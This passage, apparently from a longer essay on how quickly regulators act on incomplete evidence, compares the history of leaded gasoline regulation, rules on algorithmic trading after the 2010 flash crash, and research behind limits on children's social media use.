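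The committee concluded that there were "at present no good grounds for prohibiting" leaded gasoline, provided proper regulations controlled its distribution and use. In the published version, *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health*, Howell, Chesley and colleagues (1926) acknowledged that they had studied few people for a short time. They warned that longer experience might show that storing even a little lead in the body caused poisoning or "chronic degenerative diseases of a less obvious character". They said the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it.

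The evidence was probably too weak to justify a permanent national ban, but more than enough to justify the research and regulation the committee requested. The Public Health Service recommended a maximum of 3 cubic centimetres of the additive per gallon, which Ethyl accepted voluntarily. According to Needleman and Gee, the service never did the long-term research. Within a few years, nearly all American gasoline contained lead.

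### Kehoe's rule

Robert Kehoe, a toxicologist at the University of Cincinnati and Ethyl's medical director, told the 1925 conference that the company would stop distributing leaded gasoline if anyone could show that it was an actual danger to the public. Historians call this position the Kehoe paradigm. Its defenders could treat every study as imperfect, as Kovarik describes, while insisting that public health advocates had to prove harm.

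The rule might have been fair if its critics had been able to gather evidence, but the industry paid for nearly all of the research. Ethyl, DuPont and GM gave $130,000 to start a laboratory in Cincinnati, which Kehoe directed. According to Needleman and Gee, Ethyl and GM funded and conducted all the studies of tetraethyl lead for the next 40 years.

Kehoe argued that lead was naturally present in the body, that people excreted it about as fast as they took it in, and that it was harmless below a certain level, which he put at 80 micrograms per decilitre of blood for adults. He based this partly on finding lead in factory workers who did not handle the additive, but critics pointed out that these men worked in the same contaminated plant. Kehoe then tested farmers in a remote Mexican village and found lead in them too, but he also found it in their food and utensils. His findings showed that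 lead was common, but they did not show that it was natural or harmless.

The challenge came from Clair Patterson, a geochemist who kept finding lead contamination in his laboratory while trying to measure the age of the earth. In 1965 he reported that the air of the northern hemisphere contained about 1,000 times the natural amount of lead. This undermined Kehoe's use of ordinary people as a healthy baseline, although Patterson had not shown that anyone was ill. He then lost research funding and nearly lost his job.

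### A law about danger

In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress let the newly created EPA control or prohibit a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The EPA still had to show that the additive was dangerous, but not necessarily that it had injured anyone. Before prohibiting an additive, it also had to find that the likely replacement would be less dangerous. This is difficult to predict. MTBE, an additive that refiners later used in place of lead, contaminated groundwater.

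The EPA took three attempts to explain why lead met this test. In its first health document, in February 1972, it named an airborne lead concentration above which it considered public health endangered. Other government departments objected that the evidence did not support this. In its second, in January 1973, the EPA gave up on a precise limit for air and argued that exhaust lead added too much to what people already absorbed from food, paint and dust. In October, a court hearing a suit by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, gave the agency 30 days to decide. The EPA issued the third document and the final rule together on 28 November 1973.

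The 1973 rule required refiners to reduce the average lead content of all their gasoline from about 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams by 1979. Ethyl, DuPont and other companies sued.

### *Ethyl Corporation v. EPA*

The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, and that the harm had to come from gasoline lead "in and of itself". A three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, struck down the rule two to one. The majority opinion, published in the Environmental Law Reporter as *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), let the EPA consider other sources of lead, but the agency had to identify a measurable amount of lead in the body that came from gasoline and show that this amount caused a significant health hazard. Judge Malcolm Wilkey wrote that the only convincing proof of future harm was harm that had already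 occurred, a test that would have let the EPA act against a slow poison only after it had injured people.

All nine judges of the D.C. Circuit then reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). Judge J. Skelly Wright reasoned that, in the ordinary meaning of the word, a hurricane "endangers" a town even if it turns away without damaging it. He also noted that Congress had used different language elsewhere in the same act, where the EPA could list an air pollutant only if it had "an adverse effect" on health. Wright concluded that the EPA could restrict lead in gasoline if it found "a significant risk of harm".

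Ethyl argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be probable. Wright rejected this too, because danger depends on the severity of the harm as well as its likelihood. He wrote that the risk needed to justify regulation is "inversely proportional to the harm to be avoided". Read literally, this means that if one harm is ten times as bad as another, a tenth of the probability is enough to justify regulating it. Wright did not set a minimum probability for any particular harm, and he probably did not intend an exact formula. The Supreme Court's 1980 Benzene decision later made "significant risk" a requirement in workplace safety law.

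Wright reasoned about other sources of lead much as Henderson had. Suppose exhaust adds 30 micrograms to a person's blood lead and diet adds another 30. Neither amount is dangerous alone, but the total of 60 is. If regulators had to judge each source separately, they could never act on any of them, even though the sources together were poisoning people. Gasoline supplied about 90 per cent of the lead in the air and was much easier to control than food or old paint.

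The EPA had three main kinds of evidence that airborne lead reached the blood in significant amounts:

- Calculations suggested that the air in parts of large cities, added to an ordinary diet, could raise a person's blood lead to 40 micrograms, which the EPA treated as a warning level.
- In a study of one neighbourhood, women living 3.7 metres from a highway averaged 23.1 micrograms, compared with about 17.5 for women living at least 38 metres away.
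- In an experiment, volunteer prisoners breathed air with about twice the lead found in the most polluted cities. Their average rose from 20 to 37 micrograms in 18 weeks, while a control group on the same diet showed no significant change.

The experiment was the best of these because its controls make diet an unlikely explanation. It did not show that the prisoners became ill, and the companies complained that the prisoners' blood lead had stayed below 40. Wright replied that they were in effect objecting that the researchers had stopped before poisoning anyone.

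The EPA relied on the hypothesis that children swallowed street dust containing lead from car exhaust. Studies had found dust containing lead on the hands of inner-city children with raised blood lead, and higher blood lead among children near busy roads. An Ethyl scientist had tested eight children suspected of high lead exposure and found no sign that they had swallowed such dust. The EPA replied that the study had not measured other sources of the tracer it used, and that eight children were too few to represent the rest.

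The companies also lost because of the standard courts apply to agencies. The judges only had to decide whether the rule had "a rational basis in the evidence", not whether the EPA was more likely right than wrong. Wright said the court might equally have upheld a decision not to restrict lead. The ruling therefore allowed the EPA to act on a significant risk but did not establish that the evidence required it to.

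### The dissent

Wilkey, joined by two other judges, now called the disagreement over the legal standard a matter of semantics and attacked the evidence and the EPA's procedure. The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare had written that there was "no firm evidence at this time" that gasoline lead harmed the general public. But the Secretary had added that gasoline lead might reduce people's reserve against lead from other sources, which was close to the EPA's argument.

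Wilkey's procedural objection was stronger. Several of the studies on children reached the EPA only in the last two months before the rule came out, so the public had little chance to criticise them. In May 1973, researchers in Newark had found no significant link between children's blood lead and traffic. By November they had added more children with low blood lead and found a significant link. There may have been a good reason for the change, but outside critics should have had time to check it. The fourth dissenter, Judge George MacKinnon, accepted that the EPA had strong precautionary powers but wanted it to reconsider the rule after public comment.

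The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) argues that the late evidence did the companies little harm, because the new studies were no more conclusive than the old ones and were open to the same objections. It also defends the EPA for giving more weight to studies that found a link than to those that did not, since other influences can easily hide a real effect. Random differences in diet can do this, but other influences can also create a false link, for example if poorer families live both near busy roads and in old houses with lead paint. The EPA had stronger evidence where it compared people within one neighbourhood or used an experiment.

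### The car engineers' route

A separate rule had already begun to remove lead from gasoline because lead ruins the platinum in catalytic converters, a reason unrelated to lead's effect on health. Carmakers planned to use these converters, which clean exhaust as it passes over the platinum, to make the large cuts in carbon monoxide and other exhaust gases that the Clean Air Act required.

Congress had let the EPA restrict any fuel additive that would significantly impair an emission control device such as a catalytic converter. In January 1973, ten months before it issued the lead limits, the agency required many filling stations to sell at least one grade of unleaded gasoline. The D.C. Circuit largely upheld this rule in 1974 and treated the effect on converters as a question of fact. Engineers could settle that question in a laboratory by running leaded fuel through a converter until it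 failed, but nobody could run an equivalent experiment on children to test whether lead harmed them.

Most new cars from 1975 onwards needed unleaded gasoline, so leaded sales would have declined as old cars wore out, even if the companies had won in court. After the 1976 ruling, the EPA postponed its health-based limits, and refiners did not have to meet the half-gram average until 1980. The catalytic converters in new cars therefore probably caused much of the early reduction.

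### What later evidence showed

In 1979 Herbert Needleman, a psychiatrist and paediatric researcher, published the study that did most to change views of low-level lead exposure. His team collected baby teeth from more than 2,000 schoolchildren in two towns near Boston, because teeth record past exposure that a blood test misses. None of the children had obvious lead poisoning. The 58 children with the most lead in their teeth scored about 4.5 IQ points lower on average than the 100 with the least. The researchers adjusted for the parents' education and other differences between families. Teachers, who did not know the lead results, also reported more distraction and disorganisation among children with more lead.

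A loss of a few IQ points is hard to notice in one child but matters across a population. If everyone in a population with an average IQ of 100 lost 4.5 points, the share scoring below 70 would rise from about 2.3 to 4.5 per cent. The 1926 committee looked for recognisable illness in adult men, so it could not have found an effect of this kind.

Needleman's study was observational, and critics argued that he had not accounted for every difference between the families. Scientists working with the lead industry also accused him of manipulating data. Kovarik reports that official reviews rejected the accusations and that researchers in other countries replicated the findings.

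During the phase-out, the lead used in gasoline fell by about half between 1976 and 1980, and average blood lead in a national health survey fell by 37 per cent. Food companies were also removing lead solder from cans, which could explain part of the decline. But blood lead rose and fell with the seasons, about a month behind gasoline use, and neither canned food nor old paint would produce that pattern. Among children under six, average blood lead fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

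In 1985 the EPA estimated the costs and benefits of removing almost all the remaining lead. Its figures for 1986, in millions of 1983 dollars, were:

| Effect | Value |
|---|---|
| Lower blood pressure in adults | 5,897 |
| Less vehicle maintenance | 914 |
| Children's medical care and remedial teaching | 600 |
| Less of other pollutants | 222 |
| Better fuel economy | 187 |
| Total benefits (rounded) | 7,821 |
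| Extra cost of refining | 608 |

The benefits were almost 13 times the cost. Three-quarters of them were estimated from new research on blood pressure, but without those the benefits were still more than three times the cost. The estimate for other pollutants reflects the many drivers who destroyed their catalytic converters by putting cheaper leaded fuel in cars built for unleaded. The EPA lowered the limit for leaded gasoline from 1.1 grams per gallon to 0.5 in July 1985 and to 0.1 in January 1986.

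This analysis could not have supported the 1973 rule, because much of its data came from the phase-out itself. If the EPA had needed an analysis this good before acting, it would have had to find other evidence on the effects of removing lead from a country's gasoline.

### The endangerment standard since 1977

In 1977 Congress rewrote the standard so that the EPA could act on emissions that, in its judgment, cause or contribute to pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The new wording put the main points of the *Ethyl* ruling into law. The EPA could act before harm occurred, use its judgment when the evidence was incomplete, and regulate a source even if it was only one of several.

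The same words became the basis for federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that these gases count as air pollutants under the act, and in 2009 the EPA found that they endanger public health and welfare. In February 2026 the EPA rescinded that finding, along with the vehicle standards that depended on it. It relied mainly on a legal argument that Congress had not authorised it to regulate car emissions because of global climate change. A low standard of evidence does little to bring about regulation when the regulator interprets its powers this way. States and health and environmental groups challenged the decision in the D.C. Circuit.

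### The two decisions compared

| | 1926 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | Critics, that leaded gasoline was harming its users or the public | The EPA, that exhaust lead added significantly to a dangerous total |
| Kind of evidence | A short study of 252 men, with some animal and company research | Calculations, population studies, small human experiments and a hypothesis about dust |
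| Degree of certainty | Recognisable illness | A significant risk, with a rational basis in the evidence |
| Measure | A ban, which the committee rejected | A cut of about three-quarters over five years |

The first credible public warning that leaded gasoline might harm the public came no later than the May 1925 conference. The first official finding of danger and the first binding federal limits on health grounds both came in November 1973, about 48 and a half years after the conference. Some cities and states acted much faster, banning leaded gasoline in 1924, but their bans did not last.

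The lag was more than three times as long as the one for cigarettes. The government went decades without funding research that could have shown whether to act on lead, whereas it delayed on cigarettes even after it had accepted the danger. Congress banned leaded gasoline for ordinary road vehicles starting in January 1996, almost 70 years after the committee had asked for the investigation to continue.

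## How quickly did regulators act on algorithmic trading, and on what evidence?

American regulators approved a new rule 35 days after a sudden stock market crash in May 2010, almost four months before they published their full account of it. By contrast, American regulators took more than 15 years to require a warning on cigarettes and almost 50 to limit lead in gasoline on health grounds.

Computers were central to that crash. In algorithmic trading, a program decides whether to buy or sell, when, how much and at what price, with little or no human involvement. High-frequency trading is the fastest form. Its programs enter, change and cancel large numbers of orders within fractions of a second, and usually hold what they buy only briefly. Many high-frequency traders are middlemen who buy from one investor and sell to another moments later. In *New rules for high-frequency trading*, Ortkemper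 (2012), of the German financial regulator BaFin, warned that one algorithm's reaction to the market can trigger reactions from others, which trigger still more.

### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures, which are contracts to trade something later at a price agreed now. Their staffs reconstructed the crash in a joint report dated 30 September 2010, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote at length in *The Flash Crash*.

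Shares were already falling that day on bad news about European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The program's target was to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

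Volume was a poor measure of how much the market could absorb. If investors trade 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program like this sells 900 in the next. If middlemen then pass the same contracts back and forth and volume doubles, it sells 1,800, even though there are no new buyers. The staffs found that this back-and-forth trading was most intense just after 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, about half of all the volume, but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

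By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen more than 5 per cent in under five minutes. Buy orders had dropped to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. The futures exchange's computers then halted trading in it for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to recover.

Many individual shares went on falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent above or below their 2:40 levels. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from about $40 to one cent. Some sell orders were filled at "stub quotes", absurd prices that professional dealers posted only because they were required to offer a price. The plunge wiped out $862 billion in 20 minutes, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC approves halts for S&P 500 stocks after 10% swings*. By 3:08 most prices were back to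 normal. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, but other investors had sold at a loss and could not reverse their sales.

### Rules first, findings later

| Date | Measure or finding |
|---|---|
| 26 January 2010 | The SEC publishes its proposed market access rule |
| 6 May 2010 | The flash crash |
| 18 May 2010 | SEC and CFTC staff publish preliminary findings |
| 10 June 2010 | The SEC approves circuit breakers for S&P 500 shares |
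| 10 September 2010 | The SEC extends them to about 1,000 companies and some funds |
| 1 October 2010 | The SEC and CFTC release the joint report |
| 3 November 2010 | The SEC adopts the market access rule |

In *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the two staffs were still working with six hypotheses, including links between futures and shares and the use of stub quotes. They had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, but could not completely rule these out. They nevertheless expected the exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual shares. When the SEC approved the proposal three weeks later, City AM's *SEC approves circuit breaker rules to ease flash crash fears* called the crash "still-unexplained".

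The SEC could move this fast partly because it already had legal power over the exchanges, whereas the Public Health Service had none over leaded gasoline in 1925. Nobody disputed the harm, since it had happened within minutes and the exchanges had recorded every trade. The exchanges also wanted the rule, probably because they needed investors to trust their prices.

### Why a circuit breaker needs no theory of cause

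A circuit breaker pauses trading when a price moves too far too fast. In June the SEC (2010) approved a rule requiring every American exchange to stop trading an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent or more in the previous five minutes. For example, a fall from $40 to $36 in that time would trigger the pause on all exchanges at once.

The rule pauses trading whether the fall comes from a typing error, a faulty program, a manipulator or a rush of frightened sellers. The pause gives buyers time to notice that the share has become cheap. The rule makes sense only if some price falls reflect a temporary shortage of buyers. If bad news justifies the lower price, the pause does little good, but it usually delays trading by only five minutes. Slight evidence is enough to justify a measure whose false alarms do so little harm, and the SEC further limited the harm from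 a mistake by approving the rule as a six-month trial.

The crash provided some evidence that pauses work, because the E-mini recovered after its five-second halt, though the price might have turned anyway. A pause on a single exchange can fail if trading continues elsewhere. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed its trading in Accenture, orders went to other exchanges and the price kept falling, according to CME Group, which runs the futures exchange. CME had an interest in drawing attention to the share exchanges, and others told the SEC and CFTC staffs that the slowdown had helped by attracting buyers. Whichever account is right, pausing all exchanges at once would keep orders from moving elsewhere, and that required a common rule.

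The first version produced false alarms. On 16 June 2010, within a week of the approval, an order entry error set off a pause in shares of the Washington Post Company. In May 2012 the SEC approved a replacement called "limit up-limit down", which Nazareth, Citera and colleagues (2012) describe in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*. For most large companies, nobody may trade more than 5 per cent above or below the average price of the past five minutes. If that average is $40, the permitted range is $38 to $42, so a mistaken order at $30 fails and other trading continues. Trading pauses for five minutes only if quotes stay at the edge of the range for more than 15 seconds.

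The SEC also tightened the older circuit breakers that halt the whole market. They had halted trading only once since 1988, and did not do so in the flash crash. The SEC lowered the first threshold from a 10 per cent fall to a 7 per cent fall, a level the market would have reached 13 times since 1962.

Trading pauses have had mixed results since then. On 24 August 2015, limit up-limit down halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. The halts made some funds harder to price because dealers could not tell what the underlying shares were worth. In March 2020, the 7 per cent threshold triggered four market-wide halts, and prices fell further after some of them because the news about the pandemic really was bad. Regulators could introduce a pause without knowing what had caused the crash, but they needed experience to design it well.

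### Checking orders before they reach the market

The market access rule dealt with a problem the SEC had identified before the crash. Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, without any automatic check. By one estimate, this "naked access" accounted for 38 per cent of American share trading.

In *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the SEC relied on case reports and a worked example. Mistaken orders had reportedly driven Google's shares down by as much as 93 per cent in September 2008, and a Texas broker had lost $6.3 million in one quarter after a customer far exceeded its credit limit. For the example, the SEC supposed that a faulty algorithm sent 1,000 orders a second for 300 shares each, at $20 a share. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the orders would come to

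1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million.

The rule requires brokers to check every order automatically before it reaches an exchange, and to block those that exceed a credit limit or look like mistakes. The chief executive must certify the controls each year. The rule mostly regulates process, but it also bans naked access. Nearly all of the 47 comment letters supported the aim. When the SEC adopted the rule, it mentioned the flash crash, which had added urgency, but it changed little in the January proposal.

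The rule had applied to brokers for about a year when Knight Capital, a large trading firm, installed new software incorrectly. On 1 August 2012, its system sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders, according to the SEC (2013). Knight lost more than $460 million. Before the market opened that day, the system had sent staff 97 automated emails identifying an error, but nobody acted on them.

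The SEC's worked example had been realistic. Knight's system sent about 1,500 orders a second, compared with the 1,000 the SEC had assumed, and the firm took far longer than the example's two minutes to stop it. But the rule did not prevent the failure, because Knight lacked adequate checks and its chief executive's certification did not meet the rule's requirements. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

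Regulators were much slower to act on the exchanges' own computer systems. The SEC had relied on a voluntary inspection programme since 1989. In 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended making the programme compulsory after finding that some participants had not properly carried out the inspectors' recommendations. The SEC voted unanimously to do so ten years later (Nazareth, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015, *SEC Adopts Regulation SCI to Strengthen Securities Market Infrastructure*).

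Regulation SCI requires exchanges and other central parts of the market to test their systems, fix failures and report them to the SEC. Most of the evidence in *Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) is a list of breakdowns. In August 2013, for example, Nasdaq halted trading in all its listed shares for more than three hours after a data system failed. Because of the reporting requirement, the SEC no longer has to rely on the failures that become public.

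### The dispute over the flash crash

SEC and CFTC staff attributed the crash to the large sale and to how other traders and programs reacted to it. In *Crash Cart* (2010), CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton concluded that there was "no one culprit".

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether high-frequency traders had behaved differently during the crash. They had records of every E-mini transaction on 6 May and the three days before, with codes that identified the accounts. They used the earlier days to identify middlemen, whose holdings stayed small and kept returning to their usual level. They classed the most active as High Frequency Traders and the rest as Market Makers. Because they chose the groups from ordinary days, an account that stopped acting as a middleman during the crash still counted as one. They then compared changes in each group's holdings with changes in the price, second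 by second.

High Frequency Traders kept to their usual trading pattern during the crash, while Market Makers changed theirs. This is evidence against the idea that the fastest traders caused the crash by suddenly abandoning their usual strategy. But that strategy may itself be harmful when prices are collapsing, since from second to second High Frequency Traders tended to buy while the price rose and sell while it fell. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000.

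Other researchers doubt parts of the official account. The data company Nanex argues that the mutual fund's program always waited for buyers to accept its asking price and never sold at the price they were offering, which would make it a less likely trigger. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen found that about half of the program's orders were to sell at the price buyers were offering.

In April 2015, American prosecutors charged a new suspect, Navinder Sarao, with "spoofing", which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. Sarao traded from his parents' house in west London. On the day of the crash, his program had kept up to about $200 million of false sell orders in the E-mini market, between a fifth and almost a third of all sell orders there. He pleaded guilty in 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020.

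His conviction proves that he spoofed the market, but not that the spoofing caused the crash. He had used the same method on many days without a crash, and he switched the program off a few minutes before the E-mini hit its low. The false orders may still have further weakened an already weak market. The joint report did not mention spoofing, so a government waiting for an agreed cause would have waited nearly five years and then faced a new dispute.

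### Europe regulates on a possible mechanism

Germany acted on less direct evidence than the SEC. Ortkemper attributes Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act to possible dangers, such as overloaded trading systems and chain reactions between algorithms. The act took effect on 15 May 2013, when comparable European Union rules were still a proposal (Cleary Gottlieb, *Germany Adopts New Prudential Rules for High-Frequency Trading*, 2013).

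The act requires high-frequency traders to hold a licence and firms to label orders generated by algorithms. Exchange supervisors can prohibit a particular trading strategy. A licensing requirement normally needs stronger evidence than a reporting duty, but this one was a fairly light burden for many firms, because those already authorised elsewhere in the European Union did not need another licence.

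Germany also had a large review of the evidence to draw on. In October 2012, the British government's Foresight programme published *The Future of Computer Trading in Financial Markets* after two years of work with about 150 researchers. The review concluded that computer trading had generally made trading cheaper and prices more accurate, and it found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had made prices more volatile. But it suggested that feedback between algorithms could make markets unstable in some circumstances.

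The review supported circuit breakers and common minimum price steps. It found much less support for limits on how many orders a firm may place for each completed trade, since these could also discourage useful orders. Germany adopted such limits anyway, as did the EU in its revised Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), passed in 2014 and applied from January 2018. MiFID II also requires firms to test their algorithms and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once, and requires exchanges to be able to halt trading.

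### The rule the CFTC dropped

The CFTC, which regulates the market where the flash crash began, proposed its own rules, called Regulation Automated Trading, in November 2015. They would have required more high-speed traders to register, and firms to test their algorithms and check orders before sending them. The SEC had imposed similar duties on brokers with little opposition. But the CFTC also wanted to inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena, and firms saw that code as their most valuable secret. A revised version in 2016 covered fewer firms and added some protection for the code, but did not end the opposition.

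In 2020 the CFTC withdrew the proposal and voted 3–2 to adopt three principles. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, apply reasonable checks to orders, and report serious disruptions to the CFTC.

The majority argued that exchanges had already introduced most of the necessary controls, and that detailed federal rules would have added costs and soon gone out of date without making trading much safer. The dissenters, Rostin Behnam and Dan Berkovitz, objected that principles which exchanges already satisfied would change very little. The principles also put no direct duty on trading firms, whereas the 2015 proposal would have.

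Both sides relied on the fact that exchanges had improved their controls voluntarily. If most firms already take precautions, new rules bring less benefit, which supports the majority, but making those precautions compulsory also costs less. Knight's failure is a reason to worry about the firms that fall short, and the SEC's experience with voluntary inspections also supports the dissenters. The majority had a stronger case on source code, because the CFTC's request was burdensome and the agency hadn't shown that it would prevent many failures.

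### Learning algorithms and recent rules

Most of these rules apply both to programs that learn their strategy from data and to programs that follow instructions written by a person. MiFID II, for instance, covers any algorithm that automatically sets the details of an order.

Evidence that trading programs that learn pose special dangers comes mainly from models. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji found in simulations that such programs can learn by trial and error to trade less aggressively against one another and share higher profits, without agreement or communication. The Bank of England warned in April 2025 that these programs might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. Both dangers are predicted from a plausible mechanism, as were the chain reactions that Germany cited in 2012.

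American regulators have not followed Germany's example. In 2023 the SEC proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to eliminate or neutralise conflicts of interest in software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Critics said the proposal's definition of this software was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet and that existing law already dealt with such conflicts. In June 2025 the SEC withdrew the proposal, along with another to extend Regulation SCI to large brokers. It did not say whether the evidence supported either proposal, only that it would issue a new one if it decided to act.

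Asian regulators went further on ordinary algorithmic trading. In July 2025, China's stock exchanges began classifying accounts as high-frequency if they place or cancel at least 300 orders a second or 20,000 a day, under new rules that also allow extra fees for such accounts. India's regulator issued rules in 2025 that require exchanges to approve the algorithms small investors use, and gave brokers until April 2026 to comply fully.

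### Proof and delay compared

| | Circuit breakers (June 2010) | Market access rule (November 2010) | Regulation Automated Trading (2015 to 2020) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to prove what | The exchanges and the SEC, that prices could collapse for no good reason | The SEC, that unchecked orders could cause large losses | The CFTC, that new duties would add enough to existing controls |
| Kind of evidence | One crash, recorded trade by trade | Case reports and a worked example | Earlier disruptions and existing industry practice |
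| Degree of certainty | Near certainty about the harm, little about its cause | A plausible risk | More than the majority thought the CFTC had |
| Measure | A five-minute pause, on trial | Automatic checks and a ban on naked access | Registration, testing and access to source code |

The first credible warning about high-speed trading is best dated to February 2009, when firms in the business wrote to the SEC about unchecked orders. Some had a stake in the SEC's response. Ted Myerson, for example, called for pre-trade checks across the whole market and ran a company that sold them. The first official finding was the SEC's proposal in January 2010. The first binding measure, the circuit breakers, came in June, about 16 months after the warning. The market access rule addressed the warning more directly, but the SEC adopted it almost 21 months after the warning, and brokers did not have to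 comply until July 2011.

The lag is even shorter if it is measured from the crash of October 1987, which a presidential task force blamed partly on computerised selling. The first market-wide circuit breakers followed a year later. But the compulsory rules for exchanges' computers came ten years after the auditors' recommendation, and the CFTC never adopted the detailed duties it had proposed for trading firms.

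## What evidence lies behind limits on children's use of social media?

Researchers still disagree about whether social media harms children's mental health, and if so by how much, whereas nobody disputed that share prices had collapsed in the flash crash. Despite this disagreement, Australia stopped under-16s from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, and other governments plan to follow. In the United States, judges have blocked several milder laws for lack of proof.

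### Correlations

In 2019 the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in Britain and the United States. Other researchers had drawn conflicting conclusions from surveys like these, partly because there are many ways to measure wellbeing and many factors to adjust for. Orben and Przybylski ran thousands of defensible versions of the analysis and examined the full range of results. Digital technology use explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in wellbeing. In one survey, wellbeing was linked 4.3 times as strongly to being bullied as to technology use, and 2.7 times as strongly to smoking marijuana, according to Scientific American.

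That figure makes the link look smaller than it is, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation. A share of 0.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If the whole association were a difference between the heavier-using and lighter-using halves of teenagers, about 11 per cent of the heavier users would fall into the unhappiest tenth of all teenagers, compared with 9 per cent of the lighter users. If technology were the cause, two extra unhappy teenagers in every 100 heavier users would add up to a large number across a whole country.

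The psychologists Jean Twenge and Jonathan Haidt object that "digital technology" included television and computers. For girls and social media alone, Haidt puts the correlation at 0.15 to 0.2. At 0.2, the same calculation gives about 13.5 per cent against 6.5 per cent, or double the risk. Much of the public argument over whether social media has a "tiny effect" or carries "double the risk" therefore comes from how people measure and describe the association.

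None of these numbers shows whether spending time online makes teenagers unhappy. Unhappiness may instead lead them to spend more time online, or something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both.

### Following the same children

Cohort studies help show whether social media use comes before depressive symptoms. For *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health*, Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,195 Melbourne children every year. Those who used social media for more than two hours a day were more likely to have high depressive symptoms a year later than those who used it for less than one hour. There were 6.3 extra cases per 100 adolescents, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 9.9. For girls aged 12 and 13 there were 10.8 extra cases per 100, with a wider interval of 2.7 to 18.9. If the link is causal, that is roughly one extra case for every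 nine heavy users among these girls.

Orben and other colleagues had found a similar pattern by age in British data in 2022. Heavier use predicted lower life satisfaction a year later among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 and 15. The Educator's *Earlier social media use linked to poorer teen mental health* describes an Australian survey, taken just before the new age limit, that also linked a younger age at first use to more anxiety and depression. That survey is weaker evidence because it measured symptoms only once and relied on participants to report when they had started using social media.

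Two other large cohort studies had conflicting results. In 2025 Jason Nagata and colleagues reported on almost 12,000 American children, comparing each child with that child's own average. When social media use rose above a child's usual level, depressive symptoms tended to be higher the next year, but a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. This is evidence against the idea that the two are linked only because unhappy children use social media more. But researchers at the University of Manchester who followed about 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 found no sign that heavier use led to more anxiety or depression later. Comparing children with themselves accounts for fixed differences such as family background, but not for things that change, such as falling out with friends.

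### Switching it off, and switching it on

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of American adults to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm election. The group spent less time online and more time watching television alone and seeing family and friends. Their wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile to between the 53rd and 54th.

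In 2025, Allcott and others published a much larger experiment, conducted with about 35,000 Facebook and Instagram users before the 2020 US election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks rather than one improved users' emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The Instagram effect seemed to come mainly from women under 25.

In 2024 the psychologist Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 experiments and found an average effect of 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed trials of a day or less with trials of several weeks, and that the short ones may mostly measure the discomfort of stopping. Their objection is reasonable, but participants in all these trials also know whether they have given up social media, and many have read that quitting should make them feel better. Most participants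 are also adults. A trial in Bradford, England, planned for about 4,000 pupils aged 12 to 15, should provide better evidence on the age group that the laws cover.

In *Social Media and Mental Health*, Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022) studied the arrival of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in 2004 and spread to other American colleges in stages. They compared the change in students' mental health when a college gained access with the change over the same period at colleges that did not yet have it. This comparison cancels out anything that affected all students equally, such as a recession. Mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations more at the colleges that gained access, probably because students compared themselves unfavourably with others.

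The method assumes that, without Facebook, mental health would have followed the same path at colleges that got it early and colleges that got it late. That may be wrong, because selective colleges got Facebook first. Facebook also had no feed of content or general photo sharing then, as *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out. The study is good evidence that a social network can harm some young adults, but weaker evidence about how short videos affect 12-year-olds in 2026.

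### How a small average can hide serious harm

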